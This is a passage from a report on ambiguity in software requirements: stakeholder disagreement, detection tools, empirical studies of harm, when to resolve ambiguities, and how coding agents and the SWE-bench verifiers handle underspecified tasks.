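Language models have removed much of that obstacle. Researchers have begun to use them to conduct interviews, as in *LLMREI*, and to suggest the next question to a human interviewer, as in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*.

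A model that proposes questions resembles the outside reviewer, but it doesn't take twice the length of the interview, and it can offer its question while the customer is still in the room. The analyst still has to choose what to ask. If two students listening to the same recording mostly stop at different places, a model that can produce a plausible question after every remark will add to the possible questions, and the analyst will have only seconds to pick one.

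People can rate such questions for clarity and relevance, but high ratings would not show that the questions uncover anything the customer left unstated. To measure that, researchers need a customer whose full requirements they already know, as in the experiment with job descriptions, but preferably one who can't look those requirements up. A fair comparison would also allow a model, a human analyst and a fixed checklist the same number of questions.

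A model's wide knowledge could make it worse at eliciting requirements in one respect. The analyst got the art historian's own account of how he worked because the analyst didn't know the term "connoisseurship method". A model that knew the term from textbooks might not ask what he meant by it. It would then design for the textbook version, and nobody would notice any difference from his practice until he tried the system.

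## Ambiguity and disagreement between stakeholders

So far, this report has treated the customer as one person with one set of needs. But most systems have several stakeholders, and each may find a phrase clear while giving it a different meaning. Since the phrase doesn't puzzle any of them, they don't ask what it means.

Easterbrook (1991), in *Handling Conflict Between Domain Descriptions With Computer-Supported Negotiation*, retells such a case from research on organisations. A newly elected city manager promised to improve rubbish collection immediately. After several months, the citizens complained that nothing had improved. They had understood "improved service" to mean more frequent collections, while the manager had meant earlier, quieter and more economical ones.

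A clear definition at the start would have exposed the difference but might not have removed it. More frequent rounds can also be quieter, but probably not cheaper. Easterbrook notes that some writers use "pseudo-conflict" for a dispute that comes only from poor communication. The rubbish dispute seems to have been partly a pseudo-conflict and partly a real conflict.

People can also disagree without any ambiguity. In another of Easterbrook's examples, a manager wanted staff to use a new, longer form for their weekly reports because the old one lacked information the manager needed. The staff preferred the old form because they felt they had no time for the new one. Both sides understood the proposal. An analyst would have learned why they disagreed by asking for their reasons rather than asking what they meant.

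### Same word, different concept

In the late 1980s, Shaw and Gaines's *Comparing Conceptual Structures* described four ways two people's vocabularies can relate, depending on whether they use the same term and whether they have the same concept in mind. Shaw and Gaines were writing for builders of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice, who often had to combine the knowledge of several specialists.

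Suppose that a company wants a new customer database, and that its sales and billing departments both talk about customers:

| | Same concept | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same term** | *Consensus*: both say "active customer" and mean anyone with a current contract. | *Conflict*: both say "active customer", but sales means anyone who bought something in the past year, and billing means anyone who still owes money. |
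| **Different terms** | *Correspondence*: sales says "active customer", billing says "live account", and both mean anyone with a current contract. | *Contrast*: sales says "active customer" for a recent buyer, and billing says "debtor" for anyone who owes money. |

In this table, "conflict" means only a clash in how stakeholders use a word. Easterbrook uses the term much more broadly, for any interference by one party with another's activities, needs or goals. Sales and billing, for example, can use a word differently even when their goals are compatible.

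The difference becomes serious if the specification says, "Delete the records of customers who are no longer active." A customer who bought a machine two years ago and is still paying in instalments counts as active for billing but not for sales. If the programmer follows the sales definition, the system will delete the record of someone who owes the company money.

The two departments agree about customers who bought something recently and haven't finished paying. If most customers are like that, the departments could discuss many examples in a meeting without noticing that their definitions differ. An analyst who interviews sales first will probably use its definition to interpret billing's answers, and it will seem to fit. A summary that repeats the words "active customer" won't reveal the difference either.

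Correspondence causes less harm, though it can lead to arguments between people who mean the same thing or to two database fields for the same fact. Shaw and Gaines see it as a basis for mutual understanding because the stakeholders already share the concept. Contrast makes communication difficult but shouldn't mislead anyone. Shaw and Gaines give the example of a theorem that one mathematician proves by algebra and another by geometry, where the two proofs share only the result.

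### Finding the difference by comparing examples

Shaw and Gaines also proposed a way to detect these relations without asking anyone to define a term. First, the experts agree on a set of concrete items from their field. Each expert then works alone, naming qualities that distinguish the items and rating every item on a scale for each quality. Finally, they exchange scales, and each rates the items on the other's scales without seeing the original ratings. A program compares the results. If two experts rate the items differently on a scale with the same label, they are probably using the label for different concepts.

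They illustrate the method with geographers who specialised in mapping techniques for geological exploration. When one expert used another's 12 scales, the two clearly agreed on four and clearly conflicted on five, and the other three were uncertain. One expert thought that probability mapping required a model, and the other thought it did not. When asked, they attributed the difference to what one means by "model". The two worked very closely together, which suggests that familiarity does not prevent such differences.

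This is a small demonstration, and the ratings were not entirely stable. A scale for whether a technique "honours" the data was classed as a conflict in one comparison and an agreement in another. Shaw and Gaines think the experts' discussions between the two rounds may explain the change.

Matching ratings can also mislead. One geographer's scale for mathematical complexity matched the other's scale for computing load, but Shaw and Gaines recognise that these are different concepts that happened to go together in the techniques being rated. Similarly, the two definitions of "active customer" would look identical if every recent buyer in the sample also owed money. The choice of examples therefore matters, and awkward cases are the most useful.

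The full method is too laborious for a whole specification, because each expert completes one set of ratings for every expert in the group, so ten stakeholders would produce 100 sets. An analyst could use a much smaller version. Sales and billing would each receive the same list of 20 real customers, including some who pay in instalments and some who paid at once, and mark the active ones. Each department should do this alone, because Shaw and Gaines warn that social pressure can force a group into a false consensus.

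### Differing terms in user stories

Researchers at Utrecht University applied the four combinations to user stories. Each story names the role of the person who wants something, as in "As a visitor, I am able to view the media gallery". Sorting the stories by role therefore gives a rough picture of how each kind of user talks about the system.

Dalpiaz, van der Schalk and Lucassen (2018), in *Pinpointing Ambiguity and Incompleteness in Requirements Engineering via Information Visualization and NLP*, treat correspondence and conflict as possible sources of ambiguity. In one set of stories, visitors have a "media gallery" and administrators have a "gallery", which are probably the same thing. The word "content" is also used for media items in one story and possibly for text, images or video in another. Contrast may point to a missing requirement. In the example, visitors can contact the administrator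 through a form, but none of the four stories covers how the administrator can respond.

Their software extracts the terms from the stories and displays them in overlapping circles, one for each role. It also scores pairs of terms for how likely they are to be near-synonyms:

```
score(t1, t2) = (2 × similarity of the two terms
                 + similarity of their contexts) / 3
```

A term's context is the set of stories that contain it but not the other term. In the researchers' example, "student" and "professor" have an assumed similarity of 0.34, and their contexts 0.66. The score is about 0.45, which a later version of the tool would class as high. Readers would not confuse a student with a professor, but words with different meanings can occur in similar contexts.

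In the first test, eight students worked in pairs. Two pairs used the tool on a very large touch screen, and two used pen and paper. The pairs with the tool found 82% and 75% of the ambiguities that the participants later accepted as real, while the pairs with pen and paper found 29% and 25%.

A larger experiment did not repeat that success. Dalpiaz, van der Schalk and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Terminological Ambiguity in User Stories*, divided 57 master's students into 28 groups. Each group found at least 50 real user stories, for a total of 2,067. For each set, two other groups marked near-synonyms without a time limit, then settled their differences to produce a first reference list. Two more groups then searched the stories for 30 minutes each, one by hand and one with the tool. The group that had supplied the stories compiled the final list from all the results.

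| | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's findings that were on the final list (precision) | 60% | 51% |
| Share of the final list that the group found (recall) | 37% | 25% |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant, and it favoured the groups working by hand. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the tool because every group had already practised by hand on two sets of stories, while at least eight groups had little or no experience with the software, which was also slow. Some students complained that the software made them look at coloured words and ignore the sentences around them.

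The students' disagreement with one another is more relevant here. They marked over 1,032 ambiguities, but all four groups working on the same stories marked the same one in only two cases. Two of the four groups had only half an hour, which made perfect agreement unlikely, but two cases is still remarkably few. Several groups said they knew too little about the field to judge whether an ambiguity was genuine, whereas a salesperson could have told them at once whether two terms meant the same thing.

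Both definitions of ambiguity in these experiments covered only different terms for the same or nearly the same concept. Dalpiaz and colleagues left out the case that can hide a disagreement over "active customer", where roles use one term for different concepts. The tool shows which terms several roles share, but the analyst has to read the stories to find out whether those roles mean the same thing by them.

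Wang, Manotas Gutiérrez and colleagues looked for such "overloaded" terms, as well as synonyms, in four real collections of requirements, and report that their methods were effective. Even a perfect program of this kind would find only candidate terms. If "active customer" appears in ten requirements and none explains it, the departments' different definitions exist only in the minds of their staff.

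### Does a puzzled analyst find disagreements?

If ambiguity tends to indicate unstated knowledge, it might also indicate disagreement between stakeholders. The 34 interviews don't test this, because Ferrari questioned one customer at a time and had no second stakeholder's answers to compare.

Ambiguity in interviews may not reveal every disagreement between stakeholders. "Active customer" and "improved service" sound clear in an interview, even if two departments mean different things by them. The disagreements that stay hidden longest may involve ordinary words like these, and the analyst would find them only by comparing what different people say.

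A study could test whether ambiguity signals disagreement by having an analyst interview two stakeholders of the same planned system separately and note which terms seemed ambiguous. The researchers would then ask both stakeholders to apply those terms, and an equal number that had seemed clear, to the same concrete cases. As with unstated knowledge, ambiguity would be a useful sign only if the stakeholders differed more often over the terms that had seemed ambiguous.

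The geographers come closest to such a study, but it was their ratings that revealed the conflict over "model", not an interviewer's confusion.

### Inconsistency and ambiguity

Suppose the analyst does compare the departments and writes down both definitions. Sales considers a customer inactive after a year without a purchase, while billing considers any customer who owes money active. The specification now contains an *inconsistency*, because the definitions conflict for a customer who has bought nothing for a year but is still paying for an earlier purchase.

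The original requirement to delete inactive customers contained no clash. It was a single statement that covered both positions:

```
Inconsistency:  the specification contains p and q,
                which cannot both hold.

Ambiguity:      the specification contains only s.
                Sales reads s as p, and billing reads s as q.
```

A reviewer can find an inconsistency by comparing sentences, and a program can do the same if the sentences are in a formal language. But neither can find a disagreement hidden by an ambiguous sentence without knowing how each department reads it. Clarifying the sentence can make the specification look worse, because it exposes a conflict that the document didn't show before. An analyst whose manager counts the faults in the document therefore has a reason not to ask the departments what they think the sentence means.

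Easterbrook argues that most development methods encourage people to suppress such clashes. Because these methods require a single consistent specification, the document is often based on one party's perspective and the others disappear. The parties then understand the specification differently, and the confusion continues through design and programming. If they eventually resolve their differences, they do so outside the method, probably at a bad time, and leave no record of their reasons. In the worst case, some parties withdraw from the project.

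He concedes that avoiding a conflict is sometimes sensible, especially when a confrontation would only waste energy. His case rests on argument and examples. He cites a field study that found conflicting and changing requirements to be one of three major problem areas in software projects. This suggests that conflict is common but doesn't show how much harm suppressing it does.

Easterbrook (1993), in *Domain Modelling with Hierarchies of Alternative Viewpoints*, offers a way to keep inconsistencies on record while work continues. His program stores what people say in *viewpoints*, each of which has to be consistent in itself. When a new statement contradicts something in a viewpoint, the program creates two descendants for the incompatible statements and leaves everything else in the parent. In his example, a librarian first says that lending limits require fines, then says that there should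 be no fines:

```
Librarian:  We should maximise circulation.
            Maximising circulation requires lending limits.

   Version 1:  Lending limits require fines.
   Version 2:  There should be no fines.
```

Both statements came from the same librarian, so one person can express more than one viewpoint. The analyst can now explore each version before anyone chooses between them. For the version with fines, the analyst can ask whether they should be fixed or increase with time. For the version without fines, the analyst can ask what else would happen to people who return books late, which reveals the more basic issue of whether the library should have sanctions at all.

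Easterbrook observes that people often discover fundamental disagreements only when they reach the details, which is a good reason to follow up an ambiguity. An analyst who asked only for a yes or no on fines would have got an answer without learning about the other sanctions.

Easterbrook, Finkelstein and colleagues, in *Co-ordinating Distributed ViewPoints*, similarly argue against aiming for complete consistency at every point in development. They focus on large projects, where many people work at the same time, know different things and describe the design in different ways.

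Tolerating an inconsistency in this way is quite different from leaving an ambiguity in place, because Easterbrook's program keeps both positions visible and shows exactly where they differ, while an ambiguous sentence does neither. The record can be hard to work through, though, since ten independent yes-or-no disputes would allow 1,024 combinations and somebody eventually has to choose one. To make this more manageable, the program lets the analyst hide disputes that don't affect the part of the system under discussion.

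### Wording that lets people agree

Stakeholders sometimes prefer not to find out where they disagree. Organisational researchers use the term *strategic ambiguity* for wording that someone deliberately leaves open so that people with different aims can accept it. Gervasi and colleagues mention ambiguity's "well-known political role in negotiations" only in passing.

If both departments must approve the company's database this week and neither will accept the other's definition of "active customer", a requirement to "support active customers throughout the company" would let both sign. The project could start without either department head having to give way in public. After using a prototype, they might find that they care less about the definition than they had thought.

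Departments can also share what sociologists call a *boundary object*, something that several groups use but each understands in its own way. A customer record could be one. Sales looks at the purchases, billing looks at the balance, and both find the person by the same customer number. The departments don't need a common definition of "active" as long as the software can produce a separate list for each of them.

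The same looseness can also do harm. Easterbrook adopts the term "ontological drift" for what happens when an idea passes from one part of an organisation to another and each group interprets it using its own set of meanings. Designers may then build something that doesn't match how people use it.

Whether an ambiguous phrase helps or harms depends largely on whether the groups need a single answer. Two departments can compile separate lists using different definitions, but a system they share must either delete a record or keep it. If the specification leaves this open, the programmer will decide before the departments have resolved their disagreement, and probably without knowing about it. This would be harmless if both departments would accept either outcome.

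Postponing a dispute makes sense when something is likely to make it easier to settle, such as a prototype, better information or greater trust between the parties. Otherwise they will have the same argument later, when a screen label may still take only minutes to change but a deleted record may be impossible to recover. Postponement can also damage goodwill, because people may feel cheated when they find that they agreed to something different from what they thought.

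An analyst who asks "What do you mean by active?" in a joint meeting can reopen an argument that the ambiguous wording had let everyone avoid. Asking the departments separately first would be safer. If their needs differ but the system can meet them all, the analyst only has to give each concept its own name.

If only one rule can apply, Easterbrook's approach to negotiation is more promising than a vote on the definition. He suggests breaking a conflict down into the concerns behind it and deciding how to tell whether each has been met, before devising options and judging them against those concerns. Sales may only want old names off its screens, while billing wants to keep track of debts. Moving old records to an archive that billing can search would satisfy both.

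When no such option exists, the analyst can write both readings beside the requirement and name the person who must choose between them before anyone programs the deletion feature. This loses some of the vague wording's political advantage, because each side can now see what the other has not accepted. Sales might even refuse to sign, but the company would then face the dispute before it had lost any records.

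## When ambiguity should be kept and when it should be removed

A company that must either delete a record or keep it needs one definition of "active customer". In other cases, the client would accept any reading of a phrase, so settling on one does not improve the system. The claim that some ambiguity may rightly stay in the written requirements rests mainly on such cases. Gervasi and colleagues develop this claim with one sentence, which could come from the requirements for a library's loan system and describe what happens when a membership expires: "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month."

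### Ambiguity, abstraction and absence

The sentence has two grammatical structures, because "within a month" can set a deadline for both actions or only for the notification, which would leave the deletion without a deadline. A month could be 30 days, 31 days or the time until the same date in the next month, but for a membership that expires on 30 January, February has no such date. Even a reader who has settled both questions may wonder what counts as sending. The system could text the user or print a letter for someone to post, and the library may also want confirmation that the message arrived.

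Gervasi and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from abstraction and absence, which often accompany it. *Abstraction* means leaving out detail, which keeps a specification manageable and spares the customer from making choices that don't matter. If the library only wants a fixed limit of roughly 30 days, "a month" is a reasonable abstraction. *Absence* is the extreme case, where the text gives no information on some point. The sentence doesn't specify the wording of the notification, so somebody has to supply it for the finished system.

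A missing detail can therefore be a free choice for the programmer or a gap that the customer has to fill. If a system must "respond positively" when it finds no fault, the programmer can pick any message that users will take as good news. But if a requirement states only that the system "shall be shut down", the analyst should ask who does this and under what conditions. The library's sentence has a similar gap that is easy to overlook. If the system deletes the user's record first, it may no longer have an address for the notification.

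Customers can also leave a choice open without being ambiguous. "Within a fixed period of 28 to 31 days, which the developer may choose" gives much the same freedom as a loosely meant "within a month", and it has only one meaning, as IEEE 830 demands. The ambiguous version is riskier because it looks the same whether or not the customer has a preference. Suppose that r1 and r2 are two readings of a sentence, and that D(r) is the set of designs that satisfy reading r:

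```
The customer means only r1:         acceptable designs = D(r1)
The customer would accept either:   acceptable designs = D(r1) ∪ D(r2)
```

A programmer who sees both readings can't tell from the sentence which line applies.

### What the writer and the reader notice

Gervasi and colleagues analyse the risk by asking whether the writer and the reader of a requirement each recognise the ambiguity. The writer is whoever worded the requirement, such as an analyst or the author of an old procedures manual who has since left the company. A reader is anyone who needs the requirement to do their job, such as a programmer, a tester or a customer checking the document. For simplicity, Gervasi and colleagues assume that people who recognise an ambiguity see all its meanings, and that everyone else sees only one.

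| | Reader recognises the ambiguity | Reader sees one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer recognises the ambiguity** | Free choice: any of the readings leads to a correct system | Lost design space: the system is correct but may be needlessly complicated |
| **Writer sees one meaning** | Likely error: the reader assumes that every reading is acceptable, but only one is | Correct only by luck: the reader may or may not have the writer's meaning in mind |

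If the library deliberately left the length of a month open, a programmer who realises this can add 30 days to the current date in one line of code. A programmer who thinks only of calendar months might build a full calendar with leap years, and perhaps synchronise it with internet time servers. The system would be correct, but the programmer could have spent that time making it more reliable.

Now suppose the library wanted the deadline to cover the deletion too, and the writer never noticed the other structure. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents*, calls this subconscious ambiguation, the writer's counterpart to a reader's unconscious disambiguation. A programmer who sees both structures and considers either acceptable may leave expired users in the database for years. A programmer who sees just one structure will get the deadline right only if the writer had the same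 one in mind.

The table overlooks some reasons why writers knowingly keep an ambiguity. Gervasi and colleagues assume that these writers are indifferent between the readings, but a writer may also keep a phrase open because nobody has decided yet, or because it lets two departments sign. In these cases, a programmer who makes a "free choice" between the readings is making a decision that belongs to someone else.

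The table also leaves out the option of asking. A reader who notices an ambiguity can't tell whether the writer left it in deliberately, to permit more than one reading, or overlooked it. A short question settles the matter if the writer is nearby, but a reader who has only the document has to guess.

### More readers, more risk

Real projects have many readers, and Gervasi and colleagues point out that the chance of all of them hitting on the intended meaning falls as their number grows. If each of n readers independently picks the intended reading with probability p, then:

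```
P(all readers pick the intended reading) = p^n

p = 0.8:    n = 1    0.80
            n = 5    0.33
            n = 10   0.11
```

If each of five readers independently has about an 80% chance of understanding a sentence correctly, the chance that all five do is only about one in three. The programmer might build the right thing while the tester checks for something else, or the user manual's writer might describe a system different from the one built.

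Readers are rarely independent, though. The engineers who assumed that "water level" meant the minimum had similar training and made the same mistake. If five readers always interpret a requirement the same way, the chance that all are right stays at 0.8, but otherwise all five are wrong and have no disagreement to alert them. With five independent readers, the chance that all are wrong is only 0.0003. In about two thirds of cases some are right and others wrong, so their work won't match and someone may discover the problem. A varied group is therefore more likely to include someone who misreads the requirement, but also more likely to notice the mistake.

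An ambiguity meant to allow freedom can also cause disputes when several people read the requirement. Suppose the library accepts any kind of month, and a membership expires on 1 February in a non-leap year. The programmer counts 30 days and sets the deadline at 3 March. A tester who assumes a calendar month expects 1 March and reports a fault. A few more words in the requirement would have prevented this dispute.

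### The argument from design

The designers Gaver, Beaver and Benford (2003) make a more ambitious case for ambiguity in *Ambiguity as a resource for design*. They argue that it can be a resource for interactive products, although their field had traditionally regarded it as anathema. They distinguish ambiguity of information, of context and of relationship, and draw examples from art, including Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as a sculpture.

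In *Making Space for Stories*, a paper on ambiguity in personal communication systems, Aoki and Woodruff note that researchers who study face-to-face interaction often find that ambiguity helps people through social difficulties. Similarly, when a phone call goes unanswered, the caller can't tell whether the other person is busy or avoiding them, and both may prefer to leave that unclear.

These arguments concern what users experience, not what programmers read. A messaging service can preserve ambiguity for its users only if its programmers follow a clear requirement, such as "The system shall not show the sender whether the recipient has opened a message." If that requirement were ambiguous, a programmer might add a read receipt, which would remove the ambiguity for users.

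Dyer and Petersen (2021), in *De-signing Ambiguity*, object that Gaver and colleagues place ambiguity in the relation between finished products and their users. Dyer and Petersen argue that it arises earlier and more intensely, in the first stages of designing. Their argument therefore applies more closely to elicitation, where a customer's ideas are still taking shape, but it doesn't justify leaving ambiguity in a document from which other people will build.

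In *Against Ambiguity*, Stacey and Eckert (2003) reject the belief that ambiguity helps designers communicate, and attribute this belief to conceptual confusion. They agree that design teams must share imprecise, uncertain and provisional ideas, but argue that designers should express as clearly as possible which parts of an idea are uncertain. A sketch that doesn't show this can mislead colleagues. If a drawing of a sweater has a precise neckline, for example, the person making it can't tell whether the designer chose that shape or just had to draw something. Stacey and Eckert found that inadequate representations cause severe problems in knitwear design.

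They recommend *meta-notations*, marks added to a design to show what is provisional or uncertain, and they suggest thinking of a design message as defining a space within which others may continue designing. Applied to the library's sentence, the idea might produce something like this:

```
The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month.

Deadline:   applies to both actions. Any fixed period from 28 to 31 days
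            is acceptable, and the developer may choose it.
Wording:    undecided. The membership secretary will supply the text
            before testing begins.
Order:      open question. Does the notification need anything from
            the record that the system deletes?
```

The notes keep all the freedom the library wanted to give and, unlike the bare sentence, show whether a point is a free choice, undecided or unexplored. This is a serious objection to the retention claim. If a writer knows a phrase is ambiguous and wants it to stay open, a note is nearly always better than silence. The exceptions are phrases too harmless to be worth a note, and agreements that would collapse if anyone spelled out what the parties had left unsettled.

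The objection barely weakens the claim that a noticed ambiguity tends to indicate unstated knowledge. Stacey and Eckert's advice is for people who know which of their ideas are uncertain. The art historian who spoke of the "connoisseurship method" couldn't have marked the phrase as unclear, because it was clear to him. The customer who wanted to see the position of the bus didn't realize that the analyst didn't know the reason. An analyst who notices such ambiguities can still learn something from them, even if the customer carefully labels everything that is provisional.

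If customers always said when they were undecided or indifferent, the remaining ambiguities could become more informative, because an analyst puzzled by an unmarked phrase would have more reason to suspect a gap that the customer hadn't noticed. Nobody seems to have tested this. An ambiguity's value as a signal is no reason to preserve it. Once the customer has answered the analyst's question, the analyst has nothing more to learn from the original wording, and programmers need the answer.

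### Harm in real projects

The few studies that have looked for damage from ambiguity in requirements documents found surprisingly little, so engineers can't cite serious damage as the usual result of ambiguity to dismiss the claim that some of it should be kept.

*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* gives the most detailed case study, of a data processing system with a highly ambiguous specification. The project began in December 2007 with an estimate of 10,000 hours. By the time it ended in May 2009, it had taken more than 40,000 hours, and an independent team had found over 100 blocking faults. The contractor blamed many of these faults on the requirements.

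The researchers sampled 102 of the 279 requirements. Three experienced engineers from outside the project each wrote down what they thought every requirement meant, then compared their answers. All three agreed on only 36 requirements. They had two interpretations of another 41 and three of the remaining 25. Two reviewers with a checklist of linguistic ambiguities judged 82 of the 102 ambiguous. A program that analyses Dutch grammar found an average of 33 possible structures per requirement, most of which no human would consider.

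To see what this had done to the project, the researchers traced the causes of 40 blocking or urgent faults. They picked 35 at random and added the five that looked most like misreadings, which biased the sample towards finding ambiguity. Only one fault met their test. Its requirement had asked for batch processing "within a reasonable time frame", and the two sides disagreed about what was reasonable. Speeding up the processing took about 550 hours, less than 2% of the overrun. That requirement was vague by Gervasi and colleagues' definitions, so the researchers traced none of the 40 faults to a choice between distinct meanings.

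Missing requirements seem to have been a bigger problem than ambiguous ones. Five of the faults had no matching requirement. The researchers had attributed 27 others to incorrect programming, but when they re-examined 13 of these, they found that nine had no matching requirement either. The contractor had a lot of freedom over the design, and the testers often objected to its choices. A programmer can therefore implement every written requirement correctly and still disappoint people whose expectations nobody wrote down.

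So few misreadings may have survived because the contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear and held 180 hours of workshops with the customer. The researchers speculate that a visibly poor document prompts people to ask questions, while a polished one might give them false confidence. Their method would also have missed some misreadings, because the testers worked from the same document as the developers and a mistake made by both groups would have produced no fault report. The system was cancelled and never had the ordinary users who might have discovered such a mistake.

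*Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 industrial projects and found no correlation between requirement ambiguity and project success. Its root-cause analysis also suggested that ambiguity did not lead to more defects in testing. After interviewing experts, the team listed nine factors that raise or lower the risk from ambiguity. Co-author Daniel Berry had also co-written the handbook on avoiding ambiguity, so the findings cannot be dismissed as sceptics confirming what they already believed.

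Weak effects and rare disasters are easy to miss in a sample of 40 projects. A correlation weaker than about 0.3 would normally not be statistically significant in a sample of that size. If one project in a hundred suffered a catastrophic misreading like the one about the pumps, there would be a two in three chance that none of the 40 did. And if teams with unclear documents respond by talking to their customers more, as the data processing team did, the extra effort could cancel the harm and leave no correlation.

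Ribeiro and Berry (2020) address the same doubt in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*. They observe that all research on detecting and removing ambiguity assumes that the work is necessary and worth the effort, and they discuss both of these earlier attempts to test that assumption. They call ambiguity *persistent* when it goes undetected in a team's inspections.

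In the thesis that preceded the paper, Ribeiro looked for ambiguity in modifiers, pronouns and other references, omitted words, conditional clauses and plurals. Plurals are easy to overlook. For example, "When memberships expire, the system shall send the members a notification" could mean one message per person or a single message to everyone, which would reveal the members' names to each other.

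In the projects Ribeiro studied, the requirements engineers missed persistent ambiguities, but their normal process still prevented damage. Undetected ambiguity therefore does not always cause harm. Ribeiro still thinks searching only for these types could be an efficient precaution, and calls for more research on how common they are and what they cause.

This evidence supports tolerating ambiguity more than keeping it on purpose. The projects mostly coped with ambiguous requirements, but none of the results shows that a project did better because its requirements were ambiguous. The results also come from teams that could discuss what the text meant, so they are a poor guide to projects whose readers can't.

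### Removing ambiguity can also go wrong

The researchers who studied the data processing project rewrote five of its ambiguous requirements according to the handbook's rules. This took about half a day and increased the average length from 25 words to 46. The outside engineers then agreed on the meaning of four of the five. The fifth still contained a vague word, because making it precise would have imposed a particular solution and restricted the design more than the customer wanted. This is the best practical evidence for keeping some openness in a specification, although it supports abstraction rather than ambiguity.

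At that pace, rewriting all 279 requirements would have taken about 28 working days, which is little for a project of this size. But the half day didn't include checking that the new wording matched what the customer meant. Without that check, an engineer can easily rewrite an ambiguous requirement so that it states something the customer didn't intend.

Translating requirements into a formal notation, in which every expression has one meaning, carries the same danger in a more acute form. Someone who has noticed only one structure of the library's sentence will formalise only that one. Let t0 be the day the membership expires, t1 the day the system deletes the user and t2 the day it sends the notification:

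```
Deadline for both actions:            t0 ≤ t1 ≤ t0 + 30  and  t0 ≤ t2 ≤ t0 + 30
Deadline for the notification only:   t0 ≤ t1            and  t0 ≤ t2 ≤ t0 + 30
```

Each line is unambiguous. If the library wanted the first and the engineer wrote the second, a program that checks the specification for contradictions will find nothing wrong. A human reviewer will also find the mistake harder to catch than before, because the English sentence allowed the right reading, while the formula excludes it and looks like a deliberate decision.

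Customers usually can't write formal notation, so they state their requirements in ordinary language and an engineer translates them. In an empirical study, Kamsties and colleagues found that people misinterpret ambiguities more often than other types of defect. Formal notation is still valuable for checking consistency, but the engineer has to look for other readings of the customer's words before translating them.

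### When to settle an ambiguity

Waiting to settle an ambiguity can pay off, but the risk grows as more people start to use the text. Let g be the expected gain from waiting and c the cost if anyone acts on a wrong reading. Under the same simple assumptions as before, waiting is worthwhile as long as:

```
g > (1 − p^n) × c
```

If p is 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.2c for one reader and 0.67c for five, so the gain has to be more than three times as large to justify the same delay. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula implies that more readers and more serious mistakes strengthen the case for settling the wording early. Waiting is easier to justify when a note marks the question as open, because readers who see the note don't need to guess, so p is close to 1.

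A rule of timing follows from this:

1. Explore the ambiguity while someone who knows the answer can still be asked.
2. If it stays unresolved, record the open question beside the requirement, with the name of the person who will answer it and a date.
3. Settle it before anyone who can't ask has to rely on the text.

In their rules for writing specifications, Tjong, Hartley and Berry give similar advice for the earliest stage. An analyst who finds an ambiguity in a document supplied by the client should ask the client about it rather than quietly rewrite the sentence, because the rewrite may preserve the analyst's own misreading.

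In the library example, the analyst would ask about the deadline while the librarian is in the room and follow up on the answer. The librarian might say that the exact length of a month doesn't matter, which the analyst can record as a free choice. But asking about deletion might reveal that some members still have books at home when their membership expires. The library needs to keep those members' records, and a system built from a more precise version of the original sentence would have deleted them on schedule.

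How long an ambiguity can safely remain depends on how the project works. When programmers meet with the customer every week, many questions can wait until somebody is about to build the feature. When the customer puts the work out to tender, bidders base their prices on the text, so the customer should settle anything that affects the cost before publishing it. A safety rule that a maintenance crew will consult ten years later needs the most care, because the crew may have nobody left to ask.

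An answer also has to reach everyone who uses the text. In the data processing project, the developers clarified requirements in workshops and wrote an elaborate design, but the customer never formally agreed to it. The independent testers had little contact with the developers and based their findings on the original document. They complained, for example, that users couldn't control the application from the keyboard, although the developers had provided keyboard controls. The choice of keys had deliberately been left open in the requirement, and the testers didn't know which keys the developers had chosen.

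The rule can't help with an ambiguity that nobody has noticed. A team can find more ambiguities by doing what the outside engineers did. Each engineer read the requirements alone and wrote down an interpretation of each one, and then they compared their interpretations. This took three people three days each for about 100 requirements. It works better if one of the readers is the customer, whose interpretation decides which of the others are wrong.

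*Automatic Detection of Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, Willis and de Roeck, 2010) proposes a program that filters for *nocuous* ambiguities, those that different readers are likely to interpret differently. With it, a team wouldn't have to examine all 33 grammatical structures of an average sentence. The program can't catch a mistake that all the readers share, so a team should also test its most dangerous requirements against concrete cases, such as a tank with large waves for the "water level" requirement.

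## What language models do when a task is ambiguous

A language model that writes software from a description is in much the same position as a programmer who has only the requirements document. Developers increasingly use such models as *agents*, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps before returning a result. When the description has more than one reading, an agent can look for an answer in the code, ask the user, state an assumption or guess.

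An agent *surfaces* an ambiguity if its output shows that the task has more than one reading, through a question, a flag or a stated assumption. If the agent silently picks a reading, the user may not find out until the software does the wrong thing.

### The parts of a task

Developers train and test coding agents on tasks with three parts. The *statement* describes what to do. The *environment* is what the agent can inspect and change, usually a folder of code and the tools for running it. The *verifier* is the program or model that scores the result.

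SWE-bench, a set of test tasks from 2023, is built from reports of since-fixed problems in 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the statement is the text of the report, called an issue, and the environment is the project's code before the fix. The verifier runs tests that fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, along with tests that pass both before and after, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The agent's fix must pass all the tests, which the agent never sees.

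These tests came from the human programmer's fix, so they may suit only the reading that the programmer chose. If r1 and r2 are two readings of a statement, and D(r) is again the set of designs that satisfy reading r, the mismatch looks like this:

```
The statement allows:    D(r1) ∪ D(r2)
The verifier accepts:    D(r1)
```

An agent can correctly implement a reasonable reading of an ambiguous task and still fail the test. In one issue, a scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The issue doesn't make clear whether this was a bug or intended. The project's programmers decided to retire the setting, so the test checks for a warning that it no longer has any effect, and an agent that made the setting work instead would fail.

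An agent that guessed the right reading would probably have failed too, because the test checks the exact wording of the warning. The programmers had settled on that wording in a discussion that the agent can't read. Asking the user what they wanted might have prevented the first failure, but few users would think to specify the text of a warning.

### What the audits counted

Benchmark builders usually discard or repair ambiguous tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers helped the company screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was probably too strict. The company then chose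 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

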